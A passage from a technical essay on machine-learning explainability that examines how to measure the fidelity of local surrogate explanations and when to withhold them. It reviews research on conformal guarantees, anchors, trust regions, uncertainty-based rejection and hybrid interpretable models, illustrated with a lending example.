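Forecasters call this excess regret. The interpretation works only if $g$ is a probability, which LIME's linear formula doesn't always give. In Burger's experiment on census data, 18% of the outputs of standard LIME surrogates on held-out records were below 0 or above 1.

For classifiers, *ExplainReduce* (2025), a method for condensing many local surrogates into a few, replaces squared error with the squared Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the probabilities. Mistaking a 1% risk for 11% and mistaking 45% for 55% both give a squared error of 0.01. The squared Hellinger distance is nearly six times as large for the first mistake, so it may suit a lender better than squared error.

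A loss of 0.05 is hard to judge by itself, since it could be excellent for a black box whose outputs vary widely and useless for one that hardly varies. Burger's Target-Model Skill compares the surrogate with a simple reference predictor $r$, such as a constant:

$$\mathrm{TMS}_\mu(g;r) = 1-\frac{D_\mu(g,f)}{D_\mu(r,f)}.$$

A score of 1 means perfect agreement with the black box, 0 means the surrogate is no better than the reference, and a negative score means it is worse. If the reference is the black box's average, the score is the share of variation explained, which was 0.88 for the loan surrogate under LIME's weights. But the same surrogate scores 0.73 on just five inputs, the applicant's record and the four records that each correct one factor. Those corrections are the changes a denial notice leads people to think about.

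In this case, a lender could also test the reasons themselves. Correcting the credit history lowers the black box's log-odds by 4 but the surrogate's by 2.4, whereas the two models agree about delinquency and inquiries. With four such queries, the lender would find that the notice omits the factors with the largest individual effects.

### A good average with a bad center

The fidelity loss over a neighborhood is a weighted average of the losses in its parts. If the regions $A_1,\dots,A_K$ make up the neighborhood,

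$$D_\mu(g,f)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mu(A_k)\,D_{\mu(\cdot\mid A_k)}(g,f),$$

so a region that receives few samples hardly affects the total, even if it contains the case that needs explaining.

Burger tested how much this matters on an artificial two-feature dataset shaped like two interlocking crescents. The black box was a small neural network, and the 50 inputs to explain were all ones for which it scored the two classes almost equally. For each input, Burger fitted a logistic surrogate to 3,000 perturbations and measured its disagreement with the black box on 4,500 others. The reference for Target-Model Skill was a constant.

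| Distance from the explained input | Share of samples | Fidelity loss | Target-Model Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.109 | 0.26 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.084 | 0.58 |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.044 | 0.79 |
| Whole neighborhood | 100% | 0.054 | 0.74 |

The surrogates did worst near the explained input, where accuracy mattered most. Their loss there was twice the overall loss, and at the input itself their probabilities differed from the black box's by 0.19 on average. A lender who looked only at the overall skill of 0.74 would probably have shown these explanations.

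The experiment doesn't tell us how common this is, because Burger chose inputs on the decision boundary, where the black box is hardest to approximate, and spread the perturbations widely. But the sampling problem gets much worse with more features. If ten features each vary as much as the two did here, fewer than one perturbation in 600 million falls within a distance of 0.3. A lender who cares about inputs very close to the applicant's has to sample them separately.

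### Realistic inputs are the scarce item

A test on impossible inputs is weak evidence about real applicants, and common ways of generating perturbations produce many such inputs. Burger took five numerical features from the Adult census data, including age, capital gains and capital losses, and added Gaussian noise to the records of 250 people. About 73% of the perturbations broke a physical constraint, mostly because a capital gain or loss was negative. If someone has zero for both, symmetric noise makes each one negative half the time, so at least one is negative in 75% of perturbations. Preserving the correlations between features didn't help.

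The figure depends heavily on which columns are included. With six features, not including capital gains and losses, only 0.2% of the records from LIME's own sampler were physically impossible. But a detector that measured distance to real records flagged 36% of LIME's perturbations as unusual, compared with 10% of held-out real records.

Resampling real records avoids both problems. Burger did this in the remaining experiment, where redrawing the perturbations alone changed the top feature for 8% of predictions. Burger also shuffled columns, which keeps each feature's values but breaks up their combinations. Shuffling the numerical columns changed the top feature for 16% of predictions, shuffling the categorical ones for 18%, and shuffling all of them for 20%. Yet the average squared disagreement on the 50 nearest held-out records stayed between 0.0064 and 0.0066. A threshold on disagreement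 would have treated these sets of explanations alike, although their top features often differed. It would have been more useful against LIME's own sampler, which changed the top feature in 90% of cases and raised the disagreement to 0.017.

Several linear formulas can imitate a nonlinear black box about equally well while ranking the features differently, so low disagreement is not enough to establish the main reason for a prediction.

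A small dataset seriously limits the supply of realistic inputs, even though the lender can have the black box label as many inputs as it likes. If a lender has 500 records and holds out a fifth of them, the 50 nearest held-out records are half of all those available, too large a share to count as a neighborhood. Resampling can turn 150 real neighbors into 1,500 perturbations, as Burger did, but these still represent the same 150 people. The measured disagreement then describes those people and may not describe the next applicant.

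Testing on realistic inputs can also miss important differences between models. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, prove that two models can behave identically on all the test data and still differ greatly in how they work. Their construction uses a feature that is always zero in the test data. Suppose a lender's records contain a fraud flag that has never been set. A black box that ignores the flag and one that gives it enormous weight would return the same answers on every record, and a surrogate that omits the flag would pass the test against either one. Shakhovska and colleagues conclude that ruling out this kind of failure requires access to the model's internals. But their theorem covers only tests on samples from the usual distribution. A lender who can query the black box freely could set the flag to 1 and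 check whether the output changes, although it would have to think of testing that input.

### From a gap to a decision

Burger offers no universal threshold for accepting or rejecting an explanation, because the acceptable error depends on the application and the consequences of a mistake. Other researchers set cutoffs by convention. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) looked for simple rules that reproduce the predictions of large models pretrained for tabular data. They called a rule faithful if its probabilities had a correlation of at least 0.85 with the model's, its accuracy was within 3 percentage points of the model's, its predicted classes closely matched the model's, and it passed a test that altered the model's internals. Their rules met this standard on 40 of 49 datasets for one model and 43 for another. Moving the correlation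 and accuracy cutoffs changed these counts by only a few datasets. That supports their conclusion somewhat, but it doesn't establish what cutoff a lender should use for a denial notice.

Split conformal prediction can't choose the tolerance either, but it turns a sample of gaps into a guarantee about the next one. Fan, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference*, applied it to surrogates for simulators of cars and aircraft. The same procedure works for an explanation:

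1. Fit the surrogate as usual, then leave it fixed.
2. Draw 99 fresh inputs from the applicant's neighborhood and query both models on each.
3. Sort the 99 absolute gaps and call the 90th smallest $d$.
4. Show the explanation if $d$ is within the tolerance, and withhold it otherwise.

With a tolerance of 0.10, the lender would show an explanation with $d=0.07$ and withhold one with $d=0.16$. The general rule for $n$ fresh inputs and an allowed miss rate $\alpha$ is to take the gap in position

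$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil,$$

which is 90 for 99 inputs and a 10% miss rate. The reasoning is simple. If we draw one more input in the same way, its gap is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than $d$. This holds for any black box and any surrogate, as long as the inputs are independent draws from one distribution. A bad surrogate makes $d$ larger but leaves the guarantee intact.

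The 90% is an average over the draws of both the 99 inputs and the next one. A particular set of 99 may do somewhat better or worse, and smaller sets vary more. Averaging over the neighborhood is the bigger problem for explanations. In Burger's crescents, only 4.3% of the samples were close to the explained input, so a surrogate could exceed the tolerance on all of them and still pass a test that allows misses on 10% of samples.

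Fan and colleagues point out that a guarantee for each individual input is much stronger and hard to achieve without further assumptions. To get guarantees for parts of a region, they draw new samples inside each part. For a simulated car climbing a hill, one version of their method ended with 364 parts at 100 simulations each, so it needed more than 36,000 simulations. This is feasible with a simulator, which can start the car anywhere, but a lender with a few hundred records would soon run out of applicants for each part.

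The guarantee also may not hold among the explanations that the lender shows. It applies to $d$ before the lender compares $d$ with the tolerance, and that comparison favors explanations whose sampled gaps happened to be small. Suppose 1,000 applicants each have a surrogate that stays within the tolerance on 88% of nearby inputs, just short of the 90% standard. Each explanation still passes if at least 90 of its 99 sampled gaps are within the tolerance, which happens by chance about 24% of the time. The lender would then show about 240 explanations, none of which meets the standard.

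This particular error is small, and more queries make it rarer. With 999 fresh inputs and the 900th smallest gap, only about 2% of the same explanations would pass. The queries again take little compute, but finding 999 realistic neighbors is difficult.

A lender could instead take one gap from each of 99 earlier applicants, whose data is realistic. The guarantee would then cover the next applicant from the same population. But everyone would get the same $d$, so $d$ couldn't help the lender decide whose explanation to withhold.

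### Rules and regions that state where they apply

Another way to use disagreement is to search for the inputs on which the explanation holds and tell the reader what they are. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, did this two years after they introduced LIME. An anchor is a rule, such as "if the FICO score is 649 or less, the model predicts a bad loan", that nearly guarantees the black box's prediction whatever the other features are. In symbols, a rule $A$ that holds for the input $x$ has precision

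$$\mathrm{prec}(A)=P\left(f(z)=f(x)\mid A(z)=1\right),$$

where $z$ is a random perturbation and $f$ here returns a class. The method accepts a rule only if it is confident, from the queries so far, that the precision is at least 0.95. It starts from an empty rule and adds one condition at a time, spending its queries on the candidates that are hardest to tell apart. Among the rules that pass, it prefers the one that applies to the most inputs.

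An anchor can express the joint effect that the linear surrogate cannot capture in the loan case. Suppose the lender denies anyone whose factors add up to 4 or more. Short history and high utilization together guarantee a denial, so they form an anchor with perfect precision. Delinquency and inquiries add up to 5.5, so they form one too. Both rules are true and equally short, so the applicant might still get the notice that leaves out the utilization error.

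Ribeiro and colleagues compared anchors with LIME on income, recidivism and lending data, using simulated users who applied each explanation to new cases. Users who applied LIME everywhere predicted the black box correctly 66% to 81% of the time, depending on the dataset and model. Anchors raised this to between 93% and nearly 100%, but they covered few cases. On average, each lending anchor applied to only 17% to 29% of new cases, and each recidivism anchor to 1% to 7%.

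Ribeiro and colleagues also tried a withholding rule for LIME, in which the user applied an explanation only when it gave a high enough probability. The cutoff needed to match the precision of anchors ranged from 67% to 91% and differed widely between models even on the same data, which supports Burger's reluctance to name a universal threshold. They found these cutoffs by looking at the test data, which a real user couldn't do.

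In a study with 26 students, those who had seen one anchor for the income model answered 43% of new cases and got all of them right. Those who had seen one LIME explanation answered 89% and got 68% of those right. Anchors did not improve precision for the recidivism model. Students got 98% of their answers right with either kind of explanation, but they answered only 25% of cases with an anchor, compared with 55% with LIME.

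The anchor method never withholds an explanation, because a rule that lists every feature of the input always passes. For one person whose predicted probability of a high income was 0.57, it returned a rule with nine conditions. A reader learns little from such a rule except that the case is close to the boundary. Withholding would require an additional limit, such as a minimum share of cases to which the rule must apply.

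Anchors explain a prediction by themselves. Other researchers keep the surrogate and look for a region around the input where it stays close to the black box. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2024), in *Guarantee Regions for Local Explanations*, look for a box, meaning a range for each feature, in which the two models agree to within a tolerance on at least 99% of the volume. To test a box, they draw random points inside it and require every one to pass. A box that falls short of 99% would survive $M$ draws with probability below $0.99^M$, so at a 1% risk of error they need

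$$M=\left\lceil\frac{\log 0.01}{\log 0.99}\right\rceil=459$$

draws. The method tests many boxes on the way to the final one, and it makes the later tests stricter so that the total risk stays at 1%.

The search first finds a range for each feature alone, then combines the features gradually, shrinking the box whenever it finds a point of disagreement. Finding the largest possible box is impractical with many features because the worst-case number of queries grows like the number of ways to choose half of them, which is 252 for 10 features and 155 million for 30. The approximate search used between 13,000 and 245,000 queries per explanation on five tables with 150 to 569 records.

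Havasi and colleagues also tested whether the boxes can be used to detect false explanations. They took surrogates that gave no weight to an important feature and compared them with a black box that used the feature and one that did not. The boxes were much narrower along that feature when the black box used it, so a narrow box could be a reason to withhold. However, one accurate explanation on housing data also got a small box because the search had missed a larger one, and withholding that explanation would have been a mistake.

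The 99% refers to volume, and the random points are spread evenly over the box. Real records tend to cluster, so the 1% of the volume where the models disagree could contain a large share of the real applicants. The guarantee therefore has the same weakness as any test on artificial inputs.

Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024), in *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, use a cube centered on the input and aim for the simple model to agree with the black box everywhere inside it. Their algorithm tries larger cubes until it finds a violation, then searches between the last size that passed and the one that failed. In the simplest version, with $Q$ random queries, the probability of overlooking the worst disagreement is at most $\exp(-QF)$, where $F$ is the share of the cube in which the disagreement is nearly that bad. If $F$ is one in a thousand, the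 bound is 37% after 1,000 queries and about 0.005% after 10,000. Nobody knows $F$ in advance, so Dhurandhar and colleagues estimate it from the same queries.

With too few queries, the method can certify too large a region. In an artificial problem with 10 features, the correct distance from the center to each side was 0.1, but one version certified 0.142 after 10 queries and 0.1 after 10,000. On real data, LIME's explanations typically held over larger regions than SHAP's. The main experiments required a fidelity of only 0.75, which lets the two models differ by 0.25. A lender would probably want a stricter standard, which would shrink the regions.

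### Calibrating how much to show

Alkhatib and Lowry (2025), in *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers*, use conformal calibration to decide how much of an explanation to show. They first score each pixel's importance. For each calibration image, they find the highest cutoff at which the black box still predicts the same class from the pixels above it, with the rest blanked out. They then set a common cutoff no higher than the cutoffs found for about 95% of the calibration images, and for a new image they show every pixel above it. They prove that if the images are independent draws from one distribution, the probability of leaving out a pixel needed for the prediction is at most 5%.

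This procedure makes poor explanations larger but doesn't withhold them. If the importance scores were random, it might have to show almost the whole image. Across six image datasets, KernelSHAP needed much larger regions than FastSHAP, a faster related method that trains a network to produce the scores. A system could therefore withhold explanations above a certain size.

The calibration set consists of different images, so the 5% is an average over images, and results may be worse for some kinds of image. Showing more pixels can also change the predicted class, which may be why agreement with the black box matched the stated confidence less closely for single pixels than for larger patches. Blanking out features would be a problem for loan data too, because replacing several of an applicant's features with average values can produce a person who doesn't exist. Alkhatib and Lowry mention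 earlier conformal work on tables, including fidelity guarantees for rules extracted from regression models.

### Faithful to a model that may be wrong

Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, argues that a surrogate with high fidelity to a black box can still miss what makes the black box accurate. He trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted a linear surrogate to the network's predictions. The surrogate explained 92% of the variation in the network's output (its "linearity score") but only 67% of the variation in actual costs. The network explained 87% of the variation in actual costs, and an ordinary linear model trained directly on the data explained 78%. The ordinary linear model would therefore have been a better guide to insurance costs than the surrogate.

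The natural reply is that fidelity is only meant to measure how closely a surrogate matches the black box. A faithful surrogate copies the black box's mistakes too, which is why Burger would test accuracy separately. The insurance result may be an example of such copying. If all the models were fitted and scored on the same data, the surrogate could score worse than the ordinary linear model only by copying errors in the network's own linear trend. An explanation should copy those errors if the reader wants to know why the network gave a certain answer. That is the relevant question for a rejected applicant, and a surrogate that described borrowers more accurately than the black box did would give the wrong reasons for the denial.

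The objection is stronger when people take a faithful explanation as a reason to trust the prediction. Eshbaugh trained another network on California house prices, using only the middle 80% of the income range, so the network never saw the highest incomes. A linear surrogate imitated the network about equally well inside that range and among the highest incomes, with a linearity score of about 0.65 in both. But the network's typical error rose from 0.52 to 0.93 among the highest incomes, where the surrogate predicted prices better than the network did. A withholding score based on disagreement would have treated the two groups alike.

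## Withholding where the black box itself lacks data

The house-price network had no training data for the highest incomes, and measured disagreement couldn't reveal this. Some researchers therefore ignore the surrogate and estimate whether the black box had enough training data near the input. If it had little, its prediction is partly a guess, and on this view nobody should rely on the reasons for it, however faithfully a surrogate reproduces them.

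Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) turn this view into a procedure in *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*. They argue that a trained model summarizes the population behind its records, so explanations of the model are most relevant where records are plentiful. Where records are scarce, they would reject the explanation and tell the user that the black box lacks training, which they consider an explanation in itself.

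### Telling noise from ignorance

The black box's probability alone doesn't indicate whether it had enough data, since a 0.5 chance of default can reflect either noise (aleatoric uncertainty) or a lack of data (epistemic uncertainty). An ensemble (several models trained for the same task) can help, because its members' predictions tend to differ more where data was scarce than where it was plentiful.

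A random forest is already an ensemble of decision trees. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Random Forests* (2020) splits its uncertainty using entropy, $H(p)=-\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$. With two classes, entropy is 0 for a certain prediction and 1 for an even split. If $p_k$ is the prediction of tree $k$ out of $K$ trees, then

$$\text{total}=H\Big(\tfrac{1}{K}\sum_{k}p_k\Big),\qquad \text{aleatoric}=\tfrac{1}{K}\sum_{k}H(p_k),\qquad \text{epistemic}=\text{total}-\text{aleatoric}.$$

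The epistemic part is the mutual information between the outcome and the choice of tree, meaning how much we would expect to learn about the outcome by finding out which tree is right. Here are three forests with two trees each:

| Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.09 |

The first two forests both give an average probability of 0.5. In the first, every tree gives a probability of 0.5, and more data wouldn't reduce the uncertainty. In the second, each tree gives a probability of either 0 or 1. These predictions can't all be right, so Zhu and colleagues would reject the explanation.

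The split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on how deep the trees grow. If they grow until each leaf contains records of only one class, every tree outputs 0 or 1. The aleatoric part is then always zero, and the formula counts all the noise in the data as epistemic uncertainty. Zhu and colleagues limited their trees to four levels, which reduces this problem.

The variation among a forest's predictions may also fail to show that an input is far outside its data. Trees split only at values within the range of their training records, so if the other features are unchanged, each tree makes the same prediction for an income ten times the highest on record as for the highest itself. The predictions therefore vary no more for the extreme income, even though the forest has no data near it.

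Zhu and colleagues also tested two methods that use distance directly. One measures how far the input is from the center of each class. The other uses the input's seven nearest training records. Each record adds support for its own class, with closer records adding more, and the method assigns any remaining support to "could be any class". With two classes, this remaining share is the epistemic uncertainty.

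### Rejecting an explanation or changing its type

The procedure first rejects explanations for inputs with high epistemic uncertainty. For the remaining inputs, the user gets a counterfactual (a similar case with a different outcome) if aleatoric uncertainty is high, and feature importances from SHAP if it is low. The reasoning is that in a region where classes mix, a case with a different outcome is close by, while feature importances are likely to be unstable.

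Zhu and colleagues tested this on ten public tables with between 150 and 596 records. The black box was a nearest-neighbor classifier, which predicts a label by a vote among the labels of the seven closest training records. The counterfactual was the nearest training record with a different label. They correlated the distance to this counterfactual with aleatoric uncertainty, expecting a negative correlation. The correlations ranged from −0.45 to −0.89 with the nearest-neighbor estimate of uncertainty. With the forest estimate, they ranged from −0.69 to +0.30 and were positive on two datasets.

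The strong results follow partly from how the nearest-neighbor estimate is defined. It is high when the closest records have different labels, so a high estimate means that a record with a different label is close.

For feature importances, they measured a record's instability as the largest change in its SHAP values, relative to the change in the input, among 30 points very close to it. They expected this instability to correlate positively with aleatoric uncertainty. They computed the correlation for all test records, then again after rejecting the 30% with the highest epistemic uncertainty. The table shows averages over the ten datasets.

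| Uncertainty estimate | All test records | After rejecting 30% | Datasets where it rose | Datasets where it fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbors | 0.21 | 0.43 | 8 | 0 |
| Class centers | 0.20 | 0.24 | 7 | 2 |
| Random forest | 0.32 | 0.27 | 4 | 5 |

Rejection helped most with the nearest-neighbor estimate. On a dataset of 178 wines, the correlation rose from −0.31 to 0.52. But with the forest estimate, the correlation fell on half of the datasets, from 0.36 to 0.07 on breast cancer data and from 0.56 to 0.17 on the Iris flowers. Zhu and colleagues conclude that local methods are better at separating the two kinds of uncertainty. They may be right, but the nearest-neighbor estimate also resembles the black box they were explaining, while the forest is a different kind of model. The samples are also small, with 45 test records for Iris and about 31 after rejection.

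Even the improvements are weak evidence on whether the rejected explanations were bad. They show that aleatoric uncertainty became a better guide to stability among the explanations that remained. Zhu and colleagues don't report a direct test, which would compare the failure rate among shown explanations with the rate before rejection.

Their evidence for rejection itself consists of two curves and two examples. The curves show that a stricter threshold rejects more explanations, which would happen with any score. One example is the most uncertain record in a dataset of glass fragments. The main features in its SHAP explanation were barium content and refractive index, and on a plot of those two features the record lies far from the training data. The other example is a handwritten digit for which the counterfactual was meaningless, but they had deliberately trained the network on only 2,000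 images.

Both examples are plausible, but they are the most extreme cases in their datasets, and a useful threshold has to work for ordinary ones. The glass explanation may also have been worth showing. It revealed that the prediction depended on barium and refractive index, the features on which the record was unusual. An expert could have used that to reject the prediction.

### Disagreement among trees as a cheap score

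Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026) report the larger test in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. Their score is the variance of the trees' predicted probabilities, which is 0 if two trees both predict 0.5 and 0.25 if one predicts 0 and the other 1. If the black box is not an ensemble, they can train a forest alongside it and use the forest's variance.

A practical advantage is that the score is available before anyone computes an explanation. If the score takes $m$ queries, an explanation takes $d$, and the system withholds a share $\nu$ of explanations, the cost relative to explaining everything is

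$$q=\frac{m}{d}+(1-\nu).$$

If the score takes 50 queries per input, LIME takes 5,000, and half of the explanations are withheld, the average is 2,550 queries per input, or 51% of what LIME would use to explain every input. Measured disagreement and BayesLIME's intervals can't save as many queries, because both require fitting the surrogate first.

Mikriukov and colleagues used four tables covering wine quality, dry beans, rice grains and proteins of the bacterium *E. coli* (the Ecoli dataset). In the main test, they took 500 records from each of the first three, added noise at ten strengths and pooled the results. They called an explanation stable if at least 85% of feature pairs kept their order under noise (a Kendall's $\tau$ of at least 0.7). They withheld the explanations with the highest scores and reported precision (the share of shown explanations that were stable) and recall (the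 share of stable explanations that were shown).

With half of the explanations withheld, precision was 73.5% for Wine Quality, 99.6% for Dry Bean and 100% for Rice. Recall was 57%, 61% and 57%. These figures also let us work out how many explanations were stable before any withholding:

$$\text{base rate}=\frac{\text{precision}\times\text{answer rate}}{\text{recall}}.$$

For Wine Quality this is $0.735\times0.5/0.570$, or about 64%. The base rates for Dry Bean and Rice are 81% and 88%.

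| Dataset | None withheld | 30% withheld | 50% withheld | 90% withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine Quality | 64% | 69% | 74% | 93% |
| Dry Bean | 81% | 98.9% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Rice | 88% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |

On Dry Bean and Rice, the score removes nearly all unstable explanations at an answer rate of 70%. On Wine Quality, it withholds half of the explanations but lowers the failure rate only from 36% to 26%, and 55% of the withheld explanations were stable. Withholding at random would have kept precision at 64%, so the score raises precision by about 9 percentage points.

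The results for LIME on Wine Quality were worse. The black box was a small neural network, and the score came from running it 50 times with random units switched off. Average stability fell from 0.747 with every explanation shown to 0.725 with half withheld and 0.722 with 70% withheld. Mikriukov and colleagues call this near-constant, which is fair because individual explanations varied by about 0.11. But withholding by a useful score should have raised the average, as it did on Dry Bean (from 0.635 to 0.692 with half withheld) and Rice (from 0.751 to 0.811).

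*When to Withhold a Simple Model's Explanation* suggests that the score works poorly when it varies little from record to record. For the forests, the score's standard deviation was 1.57 times its mean on Dry Bean and 1.44 on Rice, but only 0.50 on Wine Quality and 0.74 on Ecoli. A lender could compute this ratio before deciding whether to use the score.

Ecoli is the only small tabular dataset of the four, with 235 training records and 51 test records. The link between uncertainty and instability was weaker on Ecoli, which Mikriukov and colleagues attribute to the small sample, the eight unbalanced classes and noise. They left it out of the tests on individual cases because it had too few records. The good results therefore come from tables with at least 2,667 training records.

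### What the stability tests measure

An explanation can be unstable and still be faithful to the black box. In the main experiments, Mikriukov and colleagues explained their forests with TreeSHAP, which computes a tree model's SHAP values exactly, so any unstable explanation accurately describes a forest that behaves erratically near the input. The experiments show that forests behave erratically where their trees disagree, but not that the score detects surrogates that misrepresent the black box.

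It would miss the loan surrogate. If the lender had records of 10,000 applicants with every combination of the four factors, the trees would probably agree and the score would be low, but LIME would still lead to the same misleading notice.

The score may also add little to the forest's confidence. If every tree outputs 0 or 1 and the average is $\bar p$, the variance is exactly $\bar p(1-\bar p)$, which is 0.09 at 0.9 and 0.25 at 0.5. The forests had up to 15 levels, so many leaves probably contained a single class. If so, the score mostly measures how close $\bar p$ is to 0.5, which a lender could read from the prediction. Mikriukov and colleagues don't compare the score with the forest's confidence.

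The broadest evidence is a set of correlations between average uncertainty and average stability as noise increases. Most are strongly negative, across five kinds of model and several explanation methods, but each uses only three to seven noise levels. With three levels, two unrelated quantities have a perfect negative rank correlation one time in six. More noise also tends to raise uncertainty and lower stability for separate reasons, so the averages can move in opposite directions even if the score doesn't identify which individual explanations are bad. Pooling ten noise levels in the main test has a similar effect, because separating very noisy inputs from nearly clean ones improves the score's measured performance.

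Another of their tests avoids this. They computed the scores on clean records, sorted the records into low, medium and high uncertainty, and compared the groups at the same noise level. On Wine Quality, Dry Bean and Rice, SHAP explanations were clearly less stable in the high group than in the other two. This is the best evidence that the score is informative about individual cases.

Mikriukov and colleagues also claim that low uncertainty indicates more faithful explanations. They replaced the features that SHAP ranked highest with typical values and measured the squared change in the black box's log-odds. The change was larger for low-uncertainty records, which they take as evidence that SHAP identified the important features more reliably there. But the log-odds of confident predictions start further from zero, so replacing features can change them more. A drop in probability from 0.99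 to 0.90 changes the log-odds by 2.4 (5.8 squared), while a drop from 0.55 to 0.45 reverses the prediction but changes the log-odds by only 0.4 (0.16 squared). Replacing random features in the same records would show how much of the difference comes from confidence alone.

A further experiment added columns of pure noise and retrained the models. SHAP gave these columns more weight for high-uncertainty records. With exact SHAP values, this means the forest itself relied more on noise for those records. This result supports the original argument better than the claim about faithfulness does, because the explanations are accurate but the predictions they explain deserve little trust.

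The black box can also lack data where the explainer queries it, even if it has plenty near the applicant. *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (Decker, Tresp and Buettner, 2025) shows that models systematically give unreliable probabilities on the perturbations that explanation methods use. A score computed only at the applicant's record would not reflect this. Averaging the score over the perturbations might help, if it distinguishes unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones.

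### The argument from regret

Franc and Paplham (2025), in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, give a more formal reason to abstain when data is scarce. Chow's rule refuses to answer when the expected error is high, even if no amount of data could reduce it. Franc and Paplham use regret instead, which is the expected loss of the learned prediction minus that of the best possible prediction. Let $\hat y_D(x)$ be the prediction learned from the data $D$, and $h_\theta(x)$ the best prediction if the true state of the world were $\theta$. The regret is

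$$E(x)=\mathbb{E}_{\theta,y\mid x,D}\left[\ell(y,\hat y_D(x))-\ell(y,h_\theta(x))\right],$$

where $\ell$ is the loss and the average covers every $\theta$ that the data leaves plausible. If a refusal costs $\delta$, the best rule is to answer when $E(x)\leq\delta$. The proof is short. For each input, answering costs $E(x)$ and refusing costs $\delta$, so the rule picks the cheaper option.

The earlier lender has two estimates of a 30% default rate, one based on 10 applicants and the other on 1,000. With squared error as the loss, the total uncertainty is $0.3\times0.7=0.21$ in both cases. The regret is the variance of the plausible default rates (the square of the standard error), which is about 0.02 with 10 applicants and 0.0002 with 1,000. With $\delta=0.01$, the lender would refuse to predict only in the case with 10 applicants.

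If the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true outcome, the regret equals the mutual information in the entropy split. This gives the split a justification it otherwise lacks. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) questions whether mutual information is an appropriate measure, and Franc and Paplham acknowledge that it violates axioms other researchers have proposed. They argue that it is still the best score for this decision.

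They tested the rule by fitting cubic curves to simulated data. Rejecting by regret worked best at every sample size, but with small training sets, rejecting by total uncertainty did almost as well, because most of that uncertainty came from lack of data. This suggests that separating the two kinds of uncertainty may matter least on small tabular datasets. The lender's example shows that it can still matter for yes-or-no outcomes, where the average probability determines the total uncertainty.

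In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) extended the test to real images that many people had labeled, which let them estimate the true regret. On a dataset of everyday objects with about fifty labels per image, the true total risk and the true regret ranked the images almost identically (correlation 0.99). On two other datasets where the rankings clearly differed, combining a method's separate estimates of noise and ignorance brought it only 4% and 9% closer to the best possible decisions than using the better of the two estimates alone.

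Paplhám and colleagues also found that methods good at detecting unfamiliar images were often not good at detecting regret. On the everyday objects, the correlation between the two rankings of 14 methods was only 0.18 or 0.04, depending on how unfamiliar the images were. Recognizing an outlier, as in the glass example, is therefore weak evidence that a method can identify where the black box's predictions could improve.

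The estimates can also be too low. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, trained ten neural networks on an artificial curve with a section that changes rapidly and has almost no noise. The networks all missed the shape of that section in much the same way, so their estimated epistemic uncertainty was low and their shared error was counted as noise. Zhu and colleagues' procedure would not reject such a case and would give the user a counterfactual. Jiménez and colleagues advise treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds, so a low score doesn't establish that the black box had enough data, though a high score is still a good reason for doubt.

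The regret argument applies to predictions, and Franc and Paplham don't discuss explanations. The argument supports withholding an explanation only if the prediction is withheld too. A lender with too little data to justify its reasons for a denial also has too little to justify the denial.

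## Letting the simple model predict only where it is reliable

Another way to avoid a misleading explanation is to let the simple model make the decision itself wherever it is good enough. Its explanation is then the actual reason for the decision. The black box decides the remaining cases, and those get no explanation. *Gaining Free or Low-Cost Transparency with Interpretable Partial Substitute* (Wang, 2019) compares this to a hospital where a nurse or junior doctor diagnoses patients with "textbook" symptoms and sends irregular cases to experienced doctors.

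Such a system is a hybrid interpretable model, and its transparency is the share of cases that the simple part decides. If the system explains only those cases, transparency equals the answer rate. The designers fit the simple part to real outcomes rather than to the black box's outputs, so it is not a surrogate.

### What the training rewards

Wang and Lin (2019), in *Hybrid Predictive Model*, start from a finished black box and need only its predictions on the training records. They then look for the set of rules $R$ that minimizes

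$$\Lambda(R)=\ell(R)+\alpha_1\,\Omega(R)-\alpha_2\,\mathcal{E}(R).$$

The first term, $\ell$, is the error rate of the whole hybrid. It counts the rules' mistakes on the cases they decide and the black box's mistakes on the rest, so a rule does not raise this term if the black box would have made as many mistakes on the same cases. The second term, $\Omega$, measures how hard the rules are to read by counting their conditions. It also prevents overfitting, since the search would otherwise find long rules that are very accurate on very few records. The third term, $\mathcal{E}$, is transparency, and $\alpha_2$ is its weight. If $\alpha_2$ is 0.1, a gain of ten percentage points in transparency offsets a loss of one point in accuracy.

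Suppose a lender has 500 past applicants, and the black box is wrong about 50 of them. There are three candidate rules with two conditions each, and they cover different applicants. The first covers 100 and makes 8 errors, as many as the black box makes on them. The second covers 200 and makes 14 errors, compared with the black box's 12. The third covers 120 and makes 24 errors, twice as many as the black box. With $\alpha_1=0.005$, the objective is as follows (lower is better):

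| Rules used | Transparency | Accuracy | Objective, $\alpha_2=0.1$ | Objective, $\alpha_2=0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 90.0% | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| First | 20% | 90.0% | 0.090 | 0.070 |
| First two | 60% | 89.6% | **0.064** | 0.004 |
| All three | 84% | 87.2% | 0.074 | **−0.010** |

At the lower value placed on transparency, where one point of it is worth 0.1 points of accuracy, the lender uses two rules and loses 0.4 points of accuracy. The third rule would add 24 points of transparency and lose 2.4 points of accuracy. That gain and loss cancel exactly, so the penalty for the rule's two extra conditions makes it not worth adding. At the higher value, it is worth adding.

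### How each case finds its model

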